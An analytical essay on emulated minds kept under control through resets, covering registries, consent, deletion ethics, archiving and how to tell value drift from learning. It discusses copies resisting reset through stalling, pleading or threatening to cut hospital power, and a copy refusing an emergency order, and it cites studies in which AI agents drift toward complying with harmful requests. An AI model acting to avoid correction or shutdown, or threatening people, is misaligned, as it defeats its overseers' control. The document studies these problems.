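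Established members can protect themselves by making newcomers "pay their dues", which means treating them badly for a while so that nobody wants to abandon a good name and start again. Friedman and Resnick note that eBay sellers might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear before sending the goods, and that people trading playing cards by post expected whoever had no reputation to send theirs first. They also proved that in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does significantly better than this. Honest newcomers bear the loss, which is greater when people don't stay long. By Friedman and Resnick's formula, dues use up about 5% of the gains from full cooperation if people stay for ten rounds on average, and about 14% if they stay for four.

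The owner of an emulation could use the same trick. If a firm hired out an emulated engineer who turned out to have falsified safety tests, it could restart the same checkpoint the next week under a different name, with no record. Customers who feared this would give every unfamiliar emulation, even an honest one, dull, low-risk work. If they also couldn't tell whether today's Ruth came from the same checkpoint as yesterday's, they would treat her as a newcomer after every reset, and she would never move on to better work.

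Ford and Strauss, two computer scientists, argue that people online usually escape accountability because they can discard their identities, not because of anonymity itself. Friedman and Resnick propose an intermediary that gives each person only one identifier for a given community and never reveals whose it is. People could still join under ordinary names, but others would be suspicious of anyone who did, so using the single identifier commits a person to keeping their record. In their model, this restores nearly full cooperation.

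A registry could do something similar for emulations by recording every run under the checkpoint it came from. It would also have to track descent, or an owner could escape a bad record by running Ruth for a minute and saving her again as a different file. But if the registry used a single entry for "Ruth", customers might judge a copy with three more years of experience by the record of Monday's copy. Each entry would need to show the original scan, the checkpoint and the length of the run.

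Such a registry would stop owners from disguising a bad checkpoint, but tonight's Ruth still wouldn't be around later to face the consequences of cheating. In Friedman and Resnick's model, a person who cheats is still there in the next round to suffer for it. They assume that nobody knows in advance when they will leave, and note that people who did know would be tempted to cheat just before leaving. An emulation on a fixed timetable does know. The registry mainly gives the owner and the clan, who keep the profits from a good name, a reason to choose checkpoints carefully and supervise them well. When Ruth could take a bribe, the customer still depends on her character.

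### The company remembers and Ruth doesn't

The company can also cheat Ruth, and resets make that much more profitable. Suppose Ruth starts every relationship by cooperating, and stops for good once the other side cheats. Over a hundred dealings, an honest company gains 300. If the company cheats every time and never resets her, it gains 5 from the first dealing and 1 from each of the other 99, for a total of 104. If it resets her after each dealing, it can cheat her a hundred times and gain 500, because she starts by cooperating again after every reset.

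After each reset, Ruth remembers the company only as the employer she met during the tests, no matter how it has behaved since. If she understands this before the save, she may decide to cooperate with nobody, and the company will gain only 100. A company that wants honest cooperation therefore has a selfish reason to constrain itself before it saves her, for instance by letting an outside body log every run and publish how the company treated her. The registry would then have to record how owners behave as well as how emulations do.

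The company can also repeat a negotiation until it gets the answer it wants. Suppose it asks Ruth to disable a safety system, and she has a 2% chance of agreeing on any one attempt. If the company resets her after each refusal and tries a new argument, the probability that at least one of a hundred copies agrees is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. At 1,000 times human speed, a hundred ten-minute conversations take one minute. As with tests, only the company learns from the failed attempts. Her agreement is weak evidence that the request was reasonable unless one also knows how many copies refused.

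Ruth also can't easily check what the company tells her. It might say that this is her first run, that the government has approved the work, or that yesterday's Ruth agreed to it without objecting. Hanson expects emulations to want reliable records of their copy history and to save recordings of their lives. But if the company stores these recordings, it can choose which ones to show her. He also expects emulations to agree to spend some time in simulations they can't tell from reality, so that they suspect a test whenever something unusual happens. That suspicion can deter a disloyal worker, but it could also lead Ruth to obey an outrageous order because she assumes no real people are at risk.

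Baier suggests that proper trust should survive both sides becoming fully aware of it, and that the person trusted should have had some opportunity to accept or refuse it. If the company could tell Ruth about all her earlier runs and she would still want to work for it, their arrangement meets the first condition. If the arrangement depends on her never finding out about the 99 refusals, the company is relying on her ignorance, much as a confidence trickster does.

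### "Lena" and privately held emulations

In "Lena", a 2021 short story by qntm, people use copies of an uploaded mind called MMAcevedo for jobs such as warehouse work and driving. The operators go through a "cooperation protocol" each time they start an upload. In the online discussion *Lena by qntm (2021)*, a reader posting as TophWells found this odd, because the operators could go through the protocol once and save the upload's state afterwards.

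That would cost an operator less and work better. The same procedure would let Ruth and the grid company make their promises last. If the company runs a hundred negotiations and saves the one Ruth who gave in, every later copy will wake up remembering that she agreed. Each will probably also remember her reasons and find them convincing. An inspector who interviewed one would meet a willing worker. Only a log of the other 99 conversations would show how the company had obtained her consent, so an outside body would have to record the negotiations before the save as well as the runs after it.

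TophWells reads the story as a parable about slavery and labour rights, in which bland language hides terrible treatment, and points to a later post by qntm titled "'Lena' isn't about uploading". In the story's bland language, uploads can "remain relatively docile for thousands of hours". An operator can rely on this docility as Kant's neighbours relied on his walks, even if the upload wishes no one well and the operator doesn't deserve it.

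A parable isn't evidence of how real owners would behave, and there are reasons to expect better. Hanson thinks slavery would bring owners little profit, because competition would push the wages of free emulations down close to the cost of running them. He also expects most emulations to fear that someone will steal a copy, and to take precautions. But profit isn't the only motive for mistreating people. In one online discussion of emulation, a participant worried that some owners would run private servers full of emulations simply because they enjoy power over others, and that nobody would detect it. Governments could inspect the servers, but the participant doubted that they would keep doing so. Emulations on a private server couldn't rise up against a government that stopped protecting them, as citizens of a democracy can in the last resort. Another participant replied that people would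 put enormous effort into planning safeguards once uploading began to look practical.

Ruth's best protection may be a continuing copy of herself outside the company's control, who remembers what the company has done and can tell each new run about it. She could insist on this before the save, and refuse to start work in any run where the other Ruth doesn't appear. The company could still start a copy on an unregistered computer and have an actor, or a second copy it had already persuaded, play the other Ruth. To rule that out, somebody would need to know where every copy of her checkpoint is stored, and what every computer large enough to run it is doing.

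## Whether deletion is death or forgetting, and how that affects a copy's conduct

Ruth is ten minutes from the end of a week-long run, and she knows that the company will then reset her. If she expects only to lose her memory of the week, she will probably finish her notes and wait. If she expects to die, she has a reason to prevent the reset, and she controls a power grid. Shulman writes that copies who care mainly about themselves "would prefer to escape". The company resets Ruth to keep her loyal, but expecting the reset may give her a stronger motive for disloyalty than anything she could have picked up in a week's work.

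A task copy who expects the company to delete her when the job is finished can resist without breaking out of the computer. She can live longer by working slowly, and she might also hide a plea in the handover notes or threaten to cut the power to a hospital. The company can remove the temptation to work slowly by ending each run at a time that doesn't depend on her progress, but she may still be tempted to plead or make threats. Thirty copies of Ruth would probably react to the prospect of deletion in much the same way, so the company might face thirty frightened engineers at once.

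### Parfit's relation and the forgotten evening

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagines an emulation who could make a copy of herself for a risky venture. Success would pay very well, but the copy would most likely run out of money and lose her computer. He expects many people to refuse because they dislike the prospect of such a "death", and others to think it little worse than forgetting a party because they had drunk too much. Hanson predicts that evolution will favour the second group because they will take more of these chances. Their attitude could spread this way even if it is wrong.

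The philosopher Derek Parfit gave an account of survival on which deletion might be forgetting rather than death. He argued that what matters when people hope to survive is whether someone in the future has the right psychological relation to them, rather than personal identity. *Psychological connectedness*, in the definition Shulman quotes, is "the holding of particular direct psychological connections". For example, Ruth remembers on Friday what she saw on Tuesday, or does what she had decided to do. *Psychological continuity* is "the holding of overlapping chains of strong connectedness". A woman of eighty who remembers almost nothing from when she was eight may be barely connected to that child, but she is continuous with her if she remembers being fifty, at fifty remembered being twenty-five, and so on back.

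Suppose Ruth was fifty when she agreed to the scan. A run of one hour adds less than one part in 400,000 to her life, and the Ruth who replaces her will share nearly all her memories, plans and opinions. A month adds one part in 600. By then she has started a project and made a friend, and losing them would be a misfortune, but people who lose a month of memories to a concussion don't usually think they died. A run of ten years would be a sixth of her life, and by its end she may have new convictions and think the Ruth in the checkpoint naive. Connectedness comes in degrees, so an emulation who agrees with Parfit could be calm about a reset after an hour and horrified by one after ten years.

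So far this only measures how alike the two Ruths are. Parfit's relation holds between an earlier person and a later one, and the woman who drank too much does wake up the next morning, perhaps with a hangover or a new liking for someone whose name she can't recall. The Ruth who starts work at six has no such link to the one who stopped at six. Both descend from Monday's Ruth, which makes them what Shulman calls "copy-siblings", and apart from the notes, nothing the old Ruth did since Monday affects the new one.

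If the chains that make up continuity can only run forwards in time, a Ruth who stops after one hour has no successor, however similar her replacement is. If a chain can also run back to Monday and then forwards again, she survives, but so does a Ruth whom the company deletes after ten years, because the same kind of chain connects her to the new copy. The alternative view that close resemblance is enough for survival faces the objection that few people would accept death because they had an identical twin.

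The company could also start the new Ruth at ten to six and put the two Ruths on a video call until six. They would surely agree that there were two of them. If the company waits until six to start the new Ruth, the only change in either Ruth's experience is that they never meet. A ten-minute overlap seems unlikely to turn forgetting into death, so anyone who thinks the old Ruth dies after the call should probably think she dies in an ordinary reset too.

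### Each run as a life that ends

Bradley and Saad take this view in their thought experiment about Emma, whose makers delete many copies of her while they work on her values. They describe the copies as distinct persons. They allow that a person may survive having her memory erased, but think that wholesale deletion leaves nothing of her. A reset is hard to classify under this distinction because it fits both descriptions. When the company writes Monday's state over Ruth's present one, it erases a week of her memory, but it also deletes one Ruth and installs another.

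Emma's makers might claim self-defence, since a powerful emulation could be dangerous. Bradley and Saad compare this to assassinating innocent scientists because somebody could misuse their abilities, and add that the makers created the danger themselves. They think a more promising defence is that Emma's life is so bad that ending it is the lesser misfortune. But an employer who uses this defence admits to mistreating her in other ways.

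In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) hold that two runs of the same program contain twice as much conscious experience as one. If they are right, the new Ruth's cheerful start does not undo the terror an old Ruth felt for her last ten minutes. A thousand such copies would go through about a week of terror in total, and none of their replacements would know about it.

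Comparing deletion to a forgotten evening also accounts only for what the copy has gained since the save. Deletion takes away her future too, and measured that way she loses about as much after an hour as after a month, since she could have gone on for centuries. The company may answer that she was never going to have those centuries, because it would not have started her without planning to stop her. The same answer would not excuse parents who had a child only on the condition that they would later kill it. People who think each run is a separate life will see little difference between the two cases. Those who think of a run as an episode in Ruth's life will reject the comparison, because in their view starting a run does not create a new person.

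Professional philosophers disagree about a related case, Parfit's teletransporter, which destroys a traveller's body and builds a functionally identical one somewhere else. Bourget and Chalmers asked about it in their 2009 survey of 931 philosophers from 99 departments, which they describe in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023). Shulman reports that more than a third leaned towards saying that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer towards saying that the traveller dies. A reader's comment under Christ and Pop Culture's *How Many Philosophers Believe in God?* (2026) gives matching figures of 36.2% for survival, 31.1% for death and 32.7% for other answers. The other answers are hard to interpret because people had limited options in 2009 for endorsing a combination of views, as noted by PhilPapers, which runs the survey and repeated it in 2020.

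Shulman points out that the question covers descendants but not siblings. The person who steps out of the teletransporter remembers stepping in. A reset is more like a teletransporter that builds the traveller from a week-old scan, so the person who steps out remembers nothing of the week before the journey. Some of the philosophers who chose survival would presumably hesitate to call that survival, and those who chose death would have no reason to change their answer.

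The company's safety depends on what Ruth believes about being reset, whether or not she is right, and it can't wait for philosophers to agree. It would therefore be tempted to persuade her that a reset is harmless, but a belief she acquired that way on Monday morning might not last until ten to six on Sunday.

### Consent before the copy and during the run

Before it saves Ruth, the company could ask her to agree that each run will end after a week. If she reads the terms, thinks them over and agrees, every later run wakes up remembering that she did. By the end of the week, a run may have changed her mind, perhaps because she has become absorbed in a project or fond of a colleague.

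She may also change her mind almost at once, without learning anything or wanting anything new. Before the save, a selfish Ruth cares what happens to all the copies she will become, but afterward she cares about only one. Shulman gives the example of an emulation, A, who becomes two copies, B and C. Suppose B could give up one hour of running time so that C gets three. A wants B to do it if she cares equally about both of her futures, but B will refuse if she cares only about her own. So even a selfish A has a reason to make B and C care about each other before she creates them.

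People sometimes bind their later selves too. A man who expects to get drunk may hand his car keys to a friend and ask her to ignore whatever he says at midnight. He benefits when he wakes up unhurt the next day, but a Ruth who keeps to the agreement on Sunday evening gets nothing from it afterwards.

The reset also erases her objection. If 40 out of 100 Ruths beg the company on their last evening to let them continue, the next Ruth won't know, and will sincerely say that she agreed to the terms a few minutes ago. An outside body that logs her runs could play recordings of these pleas to a new Ruth before she starts work, and ask her again whether she agrees. If the recordings change her answer, the original consent was worth very little. Even if they don't, she is answering a week before her run ends, not on the last evening, when the other Ruths objected.

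Bradley and Saad argue that an emulation's consent at one stage does not guarantee her consent at another, because her psychology changes in between. They also doubt that her consent can be informed, since testing her depends on deceiving her about what is real. They want stronger evidence of consent when a treatment is not mainly for the person's own benefit, as when someone offers a kidney to a stranger.

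A kidney donor can still withdraw on the morning of the operation. If Ruth had the same right, she could say on Sunday evening that she would rather keep running. That would protect her if she were frightened, but she could also use it if her values had drifted, which is when the company most needs to stop her.

### Willing copies and contracts

Shulman's scheme avoids this problem by using people who will not want to withdraw. Some might agree with Parfit. Others might think that deletion is the end of them and accept it for something they value more. Shulman suggests that a soldier who would die for her country once might do it a hundred million times, provided that other copies could take up her projects and commitments. He expects competition to make such minds more common. Employers can get more work out of copies they are free to delete, so if wages barely cover the cost of running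 a copy, workers who insist on continuing won't be able to pay for their computers.

Hanson replies in *Shulman On Superorgs* that none of this requires devotion. Before creating a copy, emulations can agree that it will start with certain resources and that its life will end when it can no longer pay to live. He argues that farmers have long faced starvation if their land did not feed them, and that property rights, contracts and trade were enough to coordinate them. He grants that such a world would select for people who accept these deals peacefully, but probably much less strongly than a superorganism would have to select for loyalty.

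A contract settles who is entitled to the computer at six o'clock, but a copy who wants to survive may break it, just as a starving farmer may steal grain he knows belongs to someone else. If Ruth has changed her mind, the company has to enforce the contract against her, and it then relies more on its locks than on Ruth. That may be enough for a copy who answers customers' letters, but it is poor protection against one who can black out a city. Hanson's terms do make the company safer in one way, because they allow a copy who can pay to continue. She can then try to survive by earning money, which is better for everyone than sabotage.

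On Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan asks why emulations wouldn't mostly be copies of the most "robot-like" humans, meaning humble workaholics who serve their employers without complaint. He finds this reassuring because such docile emulations would pose no serious threat. He also objects that Hanson bases his predictions about emulations on how people usually behave, although employers would copy only a tiny, hand-picked group.

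The objection also applies to trust. If only one engineer in ten thousand is content to be deleted every week, what the company knows about the other 9,999 may not be true of her. The company also wants an engineer who will refuse a dangerous order, which the most compliant candidate is unlikely to do. Hanson suspects that making human minds better suited to a perfectly loyal team would weaken them in some other way, such as by reducing their mental agility.

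Fear of death also restrains people. Shulman imagines a state that could destroy its rival in a surprise attack, but would lose 90% of its own population when the rival retaliated. Ordinary people would think this a disaster, but the members of a superorganism could quickly replace the dead and would regard the loss as no worse than a normal day's deletions. Bostrom and Shulman add that the law deters individuals by threatening to punish them, and that such threats don't work on minds ready to sacrifice themselves for a group. Courts might have to aim penalties at the group's goals, or at whoever created its members.

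Even a selfless Ruth might resist a reset. Suppose she accepts deletion because she cares more about the grid than herself and trusts the next Ruth to look after it. On Sunday she discovers that a common type of relay can fail in a way nobody at the company understands, and she doubts her notes will convince anyone. Like the soldier, she was willing to go as long as someone else could take over, and now nobody can. She has as much reason to delay the reset as a frightened copy would, and she would feel less guilty about doing so.

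### Safety and decent treatment

*AGI and Lock-in* warns that frequent resets raise severe ethical problems. Bradley and Saad see a wider conflict between safety and ethical treatment, arguing that many of the methods that make a mind safe would be serious wrongs if used on a human. Emma's makers regularly erase her memory, even when she has behaved well, so that she can't plan against them. They also watch her constantly, deceive her and remove beliefs they dislike. Yet anyone who creates a powerful mind has a strong moral reason to make it safe. Bradley and Saad don't claim that it's impossible to make a powerful mind safe and treat it ethically, but they think developers should delay creating such minds until the ethical problems are resolved.

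This argument still applies to a company that doubts whether emulations feel anything. Bradley and Saad think it would be unreasonable to put the probability that Emma's interests matter as much as an ordinary human's below 1%. Suppose the company deletes 1,000 copies of Ruth a day and believes there is a 1% chance that deleting an emulation is as bad as killing a human. Because the copies are all alike, the company would be taking a 1% chance of doing something as bad as killing 1,000 people every day, a risk no airline could operate with.

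The company also can't make up for deleting one copy by treating other copies well. Bradley and Saad point out that a thief doesn't right the wrong by giving a stranger a generous present. If the company pays Ruth's wages to her clan, the copy who earned them gets nothing, unless she thinks of her siblings' good as her own.

The company might try to give Ruth a desire to end when her work is done. Bradley and Saad discuss Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft that the philosophers Schwitzgebel and Garza imagined. Its makers give it a deep wish to plunge into the sun and send back what it learns, and it does so joyfully. An emulation like Ruth is a harder case because nobody can choose her values from the start. Her makers would have to instil the wish through long training, and she could not have agreed to that training in advance. Schwitzgebel and Garza also think that if the mission is trivial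 enough, Sun Probe lacks self-respect and its makers wrong it by creating it. The same objection would apply if Ruth gladly ended her life to check one relay.

The company could still argue that resets are the lesser evil because they prevent blackouts that would kill people. Bradley and Saad accept that such a justification is possible in principle, but they set a very high bar for it because people have often excused atrocities against outsiders by appealing to the good of their own group.

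Ruth can follow these arguments as well as any philosopher. If she concludes that the company is wronging her copies, she may resist a reset on principle, even if she isn't afraid of it.

### Storing a copy instead of deleting it

The company can also stop Ruth without deleting her. At six o'clock on Sunday it saves her complete state to an archive, then starts the next Ruth from Monday's checkpoint as usual. The new Ruth is just as fresh as she would have been after a deletion. If somebody later restarts the archived Ruth, she will remember the whole week and be a true descendant of the Ruth who stopped, so for her the archive would be more like a coma than a death.

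Bostrom and Shulman recommend something similar for the most advanced current AI systems, so that people could later revive them and improve their existence. Ideally, the operator would store the full state at every step of a run, but they think this would probably cost too much. Failing that, they would prefer the operator to store an instance's full state when ending it. If even that is too expensive, the operator could store the starting state and all the inputs, which are enough to recompute the final state exactly. But if every run contains its own experience, as Bostrom and Shulman believe, recovering Ruth by this last method means that somebody has to live through her week again.

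They think it may be reasonable to spend about 0.1% of a run's budget on storage. That equals the cost of 3.6 seconds of running time for a one-hour run and nearly four days for a ten-year run. The file would be about the same size in both cases, so archiving would take a larger share of the budget for hour-long task copies, who would fill most of the archive, than for long-running copies, who have the most memories to lose.

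Bradley and Saad are sceptical of backups. They say saving Emma at important moments reduces wrongful destruction only by multiplying wrongful creation. They also ask how her makers would decide when to save her, and what would stop somebody from eventually destroying the backups. Archiving copies also does them little good if nobody ever restarts them.

Suppose the company promises to restart every archived Ruth for some leisure. Running her slowly would spread the expense over a longer period without reducing it. The table compares the cost of the leisure with the cost of the work she did.

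| Leisure promised to each copy | After a run of 1 hour | After a run of 1 month | After a run of 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 subjective day | 24 times the cost of the work | 3% | 0.03% |
| 1 subjective year | About 8,800 times | About 12 times | 10% |

The company could afford to be generous to a few engineers on long projects, but not to millions of hour-long copies. It might delay the restarts until computing is much cheaper. Bostrom and Shulman make the related suggestion that preserving the states of early AI systems would let society take safety measures now and compensate the systems later. Ruth would have to trust whoever runs the company by then.

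Archiving doesn't suit every kind of reset. A treaty inspector's file would contain everything she saw in the other state's laboratories, which is what the reset is supposed to erase. A Ruth whose values had drifted would wake up with the same values, so the company would have to keep her away from the grid.

For ordinary work, though, an archive would let the company give Ruth a limited version of the kidney donor's right. She could choose storage over deletion, but she would have to give up the controls at six o'clock either way, so the company would keep its safeguard. This could calm her only if she believed her file would last, and after a reset she can't remember what happened to the earlier Ruths. An independent archive could occasionally restart one of them to talk with the current Ruth. That would be good evidence that the archive keeps its promises, but it would also give a Ruth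 whose values had drifted an hour alone with the person most likely to listen to her.

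## Telling value drift from learning, and deciding when to reset

A reset replaces Ruth with an earlier version of her, so it helps only if the earlier version was better. If she has grown careless or disloyal since Monday, the company gains by restoring Monday's saved state. If she has learned something, or has realised that one of the company's rules is wrong, the company loses a more knowledgeable engineer and may never find out that it did.

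Suppose Ruth has been running for a year when a heatwave pushes demand above what the power stations can supply. The emergency plan requires her to cut off a district called Eastfield first. She refuses, and offers to rotate shorter cuts around the whole city. The company starts a copy of her from the checkpoint and gives it the same order, and the copy obeys at once. Something in the past year has changed what Ruth is willing to do. Her supervisor can reset her to the version that obeys, but the copy's obedience doesn't show that the order was right.

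### Why skills and values are hard to separate

*AGI and Lock-in* considers AI systems that store their goal separately from their knowledge, so that learning new facts doesn't change the goal. If Ruth's brain worked this way, the company could compare her aims with the saved ones and ignore the rest. But human values seem to be "a distributed combination of many heuristics, intuitions, and patterns of thought", and an emulation's values would be distributed in the same way.

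Ruth's concern for safety consists partly of what she notices and what makes her uncomfortable. She notices unlabelled cables, and a skipped check bothers her until someone does it. These habits also make her good at her job. When she learns which alarms are harmless, those alarms stop making her uneasy. But if she also stops being uneasy about alarms that only resemble the harmless ones, she cares a little less about safety than she did, and nobody, including Ruth, could say which day she stopped learning and started to drift.

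Her values can also shift because the concepts in them do. Suppose she promised on Monday to report every near miss, by which she meant any event that could have injured someone. During the year, automatic breakers stop hundreds of such events, and she gradually comes to use the term only for the ones the breakers miss. She still believes she reports every near miss. Error correction can keep the Monday file intact for millions of years, but it can't prevent changes that a brain makes while working as it should.

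*AGI and Lock-in* lists several things that change what people want, including hunger, ageing, social pressure and new information. The company can keep Ruth's virtual body fed and choose her colleagues carefully, but it can't shield her from new information because she needs it for her work.

The only measurements of anything similar come from AI agents, which are language models that use software tools and can keep notes on past tasks. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, let agents based on seven models collect notes from harmless tasks and then gave them harmful ones. All seven became more likely to comply. In one test of web browsing, the compliance rate of OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 37% to 50%. When the researchers replaced the notes with other text of the same length, compliance stayed close to its original rate. The notes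 described how to get things done, which apparently made the agents readier to act. Notes of past refusals restored some caution, but the agents then refused harmless requests too. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, report that three rounds of notes on programming tasks cut one model's refusals of harmful requests from 99.4% to 54.4%. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found that stored preferences, such as impatience, affected decisions where they did not apply. Other results are more reassuring. *Drift No More?* (2025) reports that drift in long conversations levels off and that reminders of the goal reduce it. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, found that most newer models kept to their goal under pressure, though many picked up a weaker agent's drift when they continued its work. The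 experiments with notes left the model itself unchanged, so these agents resemble a Ruth with handover notes more than one whose synapses have changed.

### Three readings of a refusal

Ruth may have refused because something corrupted her. She might have become friends with an engineer who lives in Eastfield, or discovered that she enjoys overruling her supervisors. Or she may know something that Monday's Ruth doesn't. Perhaps forty people in Eastfield now depend on breathing machines whose batteries last two hours, and the plan predates the machines. Or she may have grown morally, having seen the plan cut power to the same poor district every summer because it ranks districts by expected complaints, and come to think this is unfair.

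The easiest explanation to test is that Ruth refused because she learned new facts. The company can check whether the machines exist, then tell a Ruth restored from the saved state about them and nothing else. If she also refuses, the original Ruth's values may not have changed.

Even if Ruth's facts are true, her motive may be bad, since she may have gone looking for a respectable reason to protect her friend. The company can test this by copying the year-old Ruth and telling the copy, convincingly, that the machines are in Westfield and that Eastfield has none. If the copy then agrees to cut off Eastfield, the machines were probably her reason, but if she finds a new excuse, they probably weren't. It would also be evidence of corruption if Ruth gave different people different reasons, or hid her objection until the emergency made her hard to replace. But hiding it is weaker evidence than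 it looks, because an honest engineer might also keep quiet if she expected the company to reset her for speaking up.

Moral growth is harder to establish. Suppose a fresh Ruth hears how the authors ranked the districts and replies that the ranking is unfair, but that an emergency is no time to change it. The year-old Ruth disagrees, and neither is missing a fact. The year-old Ruth's case would be stronger if her reason followed from something she already cared about on Monday, if she had raised it openly in the spring, and if she applied the same principle to a district where she lost something by it. These tests show that she is sincere, but a sincere fanatic could pass them too, so somebody still has to judge whether she is right.

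By resetting her, the company leaves that judgment to Monday's Ruth. Norlin (1995), reviewing a paper by the philosopher Connie Rosati, describes a well-known group of theories, called "full information" accounts, on which what is good for a person is roughly what she would want if she fully understood her situation and the lives open to her. Ruth after a year is closer to that ideal than Monday's Ruth, so these theories support relying on her judgment instead. Rosati rejects them, partly because she thinks a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. Her argument concerns a person's own good, but the company could borrow the idea. It chose Ruth for certain commitments, and a later Ruth's greater knowledge gives her more authority only if she still has those commitments.

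The three readings can all be true at once. Ruth might have learned about the breathing machines from her friend and begun to think about fairness because she liked him. People often come to care about an injustice because they know someone it affects, so the friendship alone doesn't discredit her conclusion.

### Signs of drift

*AGI and Lock-in* gives three grounds for suspecting that a mind's values have drifted, each with a way of checking.

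One sign of drift is that the mind now wants something that plainly contradicts values it stated clearly beforehand. If Monday's Ruth promised never to falsify a test result and the Ruth who has been running for a year falsifies one, the company can recognize the problem without a theory of moral growth. The company can make this check more useful by asking her, before it saves her, for a list of things she would never want to do.

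The list will be short, because few values are that clear. Monday's Ruth also said she would follow the emergency plan and protect the public, and in Eastfield she can't do both. People state rules without foreseeing the exceptions, so breaking a rule may be what the earlier self would have wanted. Ruth can also drift while still following the wording of the list. If she now counts fewer events as a "near miss", she breaks her original promise while keeping it as she now understands it.

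The company can check such cases by giving an earlier, less informed Ruth a short but faithful summary of what the later one wants and why. If the earlier Ruth is confident that the later one has broken a rule she never wanted broken, the company has reason to suspect drift. Disagreement alone isn't enough, because the later Ruth is supposed to have learned things. The paper suggests having limited AI systems search for accurate summaries that would make the earlier version object.

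Such a search presents only the case against the year-old Ruth. "Ruth disobeyed a direct order in an emergency and put the hospital at risk to spare a district where she has a friend" might be accurate in every word. Suppose each accurate summary of a sound decision has a 5% chance of turning Monday's Ruth against it. If the company tries fifty independent summaries, the chance that at least one turns her against it is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. It would be fairer to let the year-old Ruth write a summary as well, or let Monday's Ruth question her directly, as the paper also proposes. But the more Monday's Ruth hears, the less she remains an uninformed judge.

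A faithful summary may not exist if the later Ruth relies on judgment she can't put into words. A nurse who had only worked with adults might confidently reject a colleague's correct decision about a newborn, because some signs of infection are reversed at that age. What the later Ruth has learned may look just as wrong to the earlier Ruth.

The verdict is also suspect if it depends on something that should be irrelevant by the mind's own standards, such as the order in which it heard the arguments. If there are four arguments about Eastfield, the company can test all 24 possible orders by starting 24 copies of Monday's Ruth and giving each a different one. If 23 of the 24 refuse to cut off Eastfield, the conclusion at least doesn't come from the order of the arguments. Karnofsky's *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* suggests a similar check for prejudice, in which copies of a person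 hear the same arguments from speakers of different apparent race or sex.

They could still share a mistake, for instance if the documents they read were forged. Order can also matter for innocent reasons. A student who meets algebra before arithmetic will learn less than one who meets arithmetic first. And while the company can rearrange four arguments, it would have to run Ruth through another year to find out whether she would have reached the same view if the heatwave had come before the friendship.

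Suppose the 24 copies split evenly. In 1994, the philosopher David Sobel raised a related problem for the idea that an ideally informed person could judge how good different lives would be for her. Gwern's *Against utilitarianism* summarizes the argument, with replies from readers, and describes two kinds of judge. A "serial" judge lives one life after another and remembers them, so she knows too much to live the later ones as an ordinary person would. An "amnesia" judge doesn't carry her memories over, but her verdicts may contradict one another. Fresh copies of Ruth are amnesia judges. Gwern answers that a judge can be useful without being infallible. One reader adds that if some well-informed versions of a person recommend one life and others recommend another, perhaps neither life is better. An even split over Eastfield may likewise mean that the question is close, and it gives the company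 no reason to think half the copies have gone wrong.

*AGI and Lock-in* suggests that an institution with a strong fear of drift could respond to such a split by choosing an imperfect but definitely not catastrophic option, and then avoiding the arguments that caused the split. In Eastfield, the rotating cuts that Ruth proposed might be such an option. At other times, no such option exists. For example, if she refuses to cut off anyone while demand exceeds supply, the whole grid may fail.

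### Fresh copies as supervisors

*AGI and Lock-in* also proposes that fresh copies supervise experienced workers every day, mainly to prevent disasters. A fresh Ruth may be unable to tell whether a new protection scheme is elegant, but she can see that it prevents anyone from switching off the line during a repair.

She will also stop many decisions that look wrong only because she lacks the background. Suppose experienced Ruths make 1,000 decisions that a fresh Ruth wouldn't, ten because of drift and 990 because they know more. If a fresh supervisor stops nine of the ten bad decisions and a fifth of the good ones, 198 of the 207 decisions she stops will be sound. If the company reset a worker after every objection, about 96% of the resets would remove an engineer who was right. It would do better to treat an objection as a reason to pause and investigate.

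The company could narrow the gap with a ladder of supervisors, in which a Ruth with one month's experience checks one with two months', and so on up to a year. Each would understand most of what she was checking. But each might also accept a change too small to worry about, and after eleven such steps, the year-old Ruth could want things that would horrify Monday's Ruth. A Ruth straight from the checkpoint would still have to check the year-old Ruth now and then, and she would face the same difficulty the ladder was meant to avoid.

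*AGI and Lock-in* also describes a simpler arrangement for supervisors, in which a central group of judges decides what the institution's goals require. Supervisors check only whether each worker has a roughly accurate idea of what the judges would decide and wants to act on it. At Eastfield, the supervisor would ask the year-old Ruth what a panel of Monday's Ruths would say. If she expects them to agree with her once they hear about the breathing machines, the company can ask them. If she knows they would disagree and refuses anyway, she fails the check.

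This arrangement distinguishes new facts from disloyalty quite well, but it can't distinguish moral growth from corruption. If Ruth has come to see that the plan is unjust, she knows that the Monday panel would follow it, and the arrangement treats her exactly as it would if she had taken a bribe.

Supervisors who listen to the year-old Ruth's reasons may also come to share them. The paper suggests that supervisors could prevent this by monitoring selected parts of a worker's thinking for large changes in her goals, without learning what caused them. This would protect them from corrupting arguments, but it would also keep them from hearing good ones. A supervisor would know that Ruth had changed her mind about Eastfield, but not that people there depended on breathing machines. This monitoring would also require a much better understanding of brains than Hanson expects anyone to have.

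### Faults that every reset restores

All these checks compare the later Ruth with the checkpoint, so they can't reveal a fault that was already there. Suppose Ruth has always underestimated how dangerous floods are, because she trained in a dry region. In her eighth month, a river floods one of her substations and she changes her mind. A new supervisor thinks she has become timid. Each time the company resets her to the checkpoint, it restores the error along with her original values.

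*Against utilitarianism* quotes the philosopher David Enoch on an analogy that helps explain what is wrong here. People make sure that a watch has a good battery because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the reading determined the time, the watch could never be wrong, and there would be no reason to look after it. The company can treat Monday's Ruth like a good watch, as evidence about the right decision, and accept that a later Ruth may be better evidence. Or it can decide that whatever Monday's Ruth wants is right. Then every departure counts as drift, and no amount of experience with floods could show that she was mistaken. A company that tests her before saving her evidently thinks she can be wrong.

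A checkpoint that was right when the company saved it can also become wrong. Suppose a tenth of what Ruth knows about the grid goes out of date each year. After five years, about 41% of it is obsolete, and she doesn't know which parts. Briefings can fill the gap, but they can also sway her. If the grid comes to run on millions of household batteries that trade power with one another, Monday's Ruth can't say what her rules require until somebody explains the new system, and different explanations may lead her to different answers. It therefore becomes less meaningful to say that she judges by her original values as the world changes.

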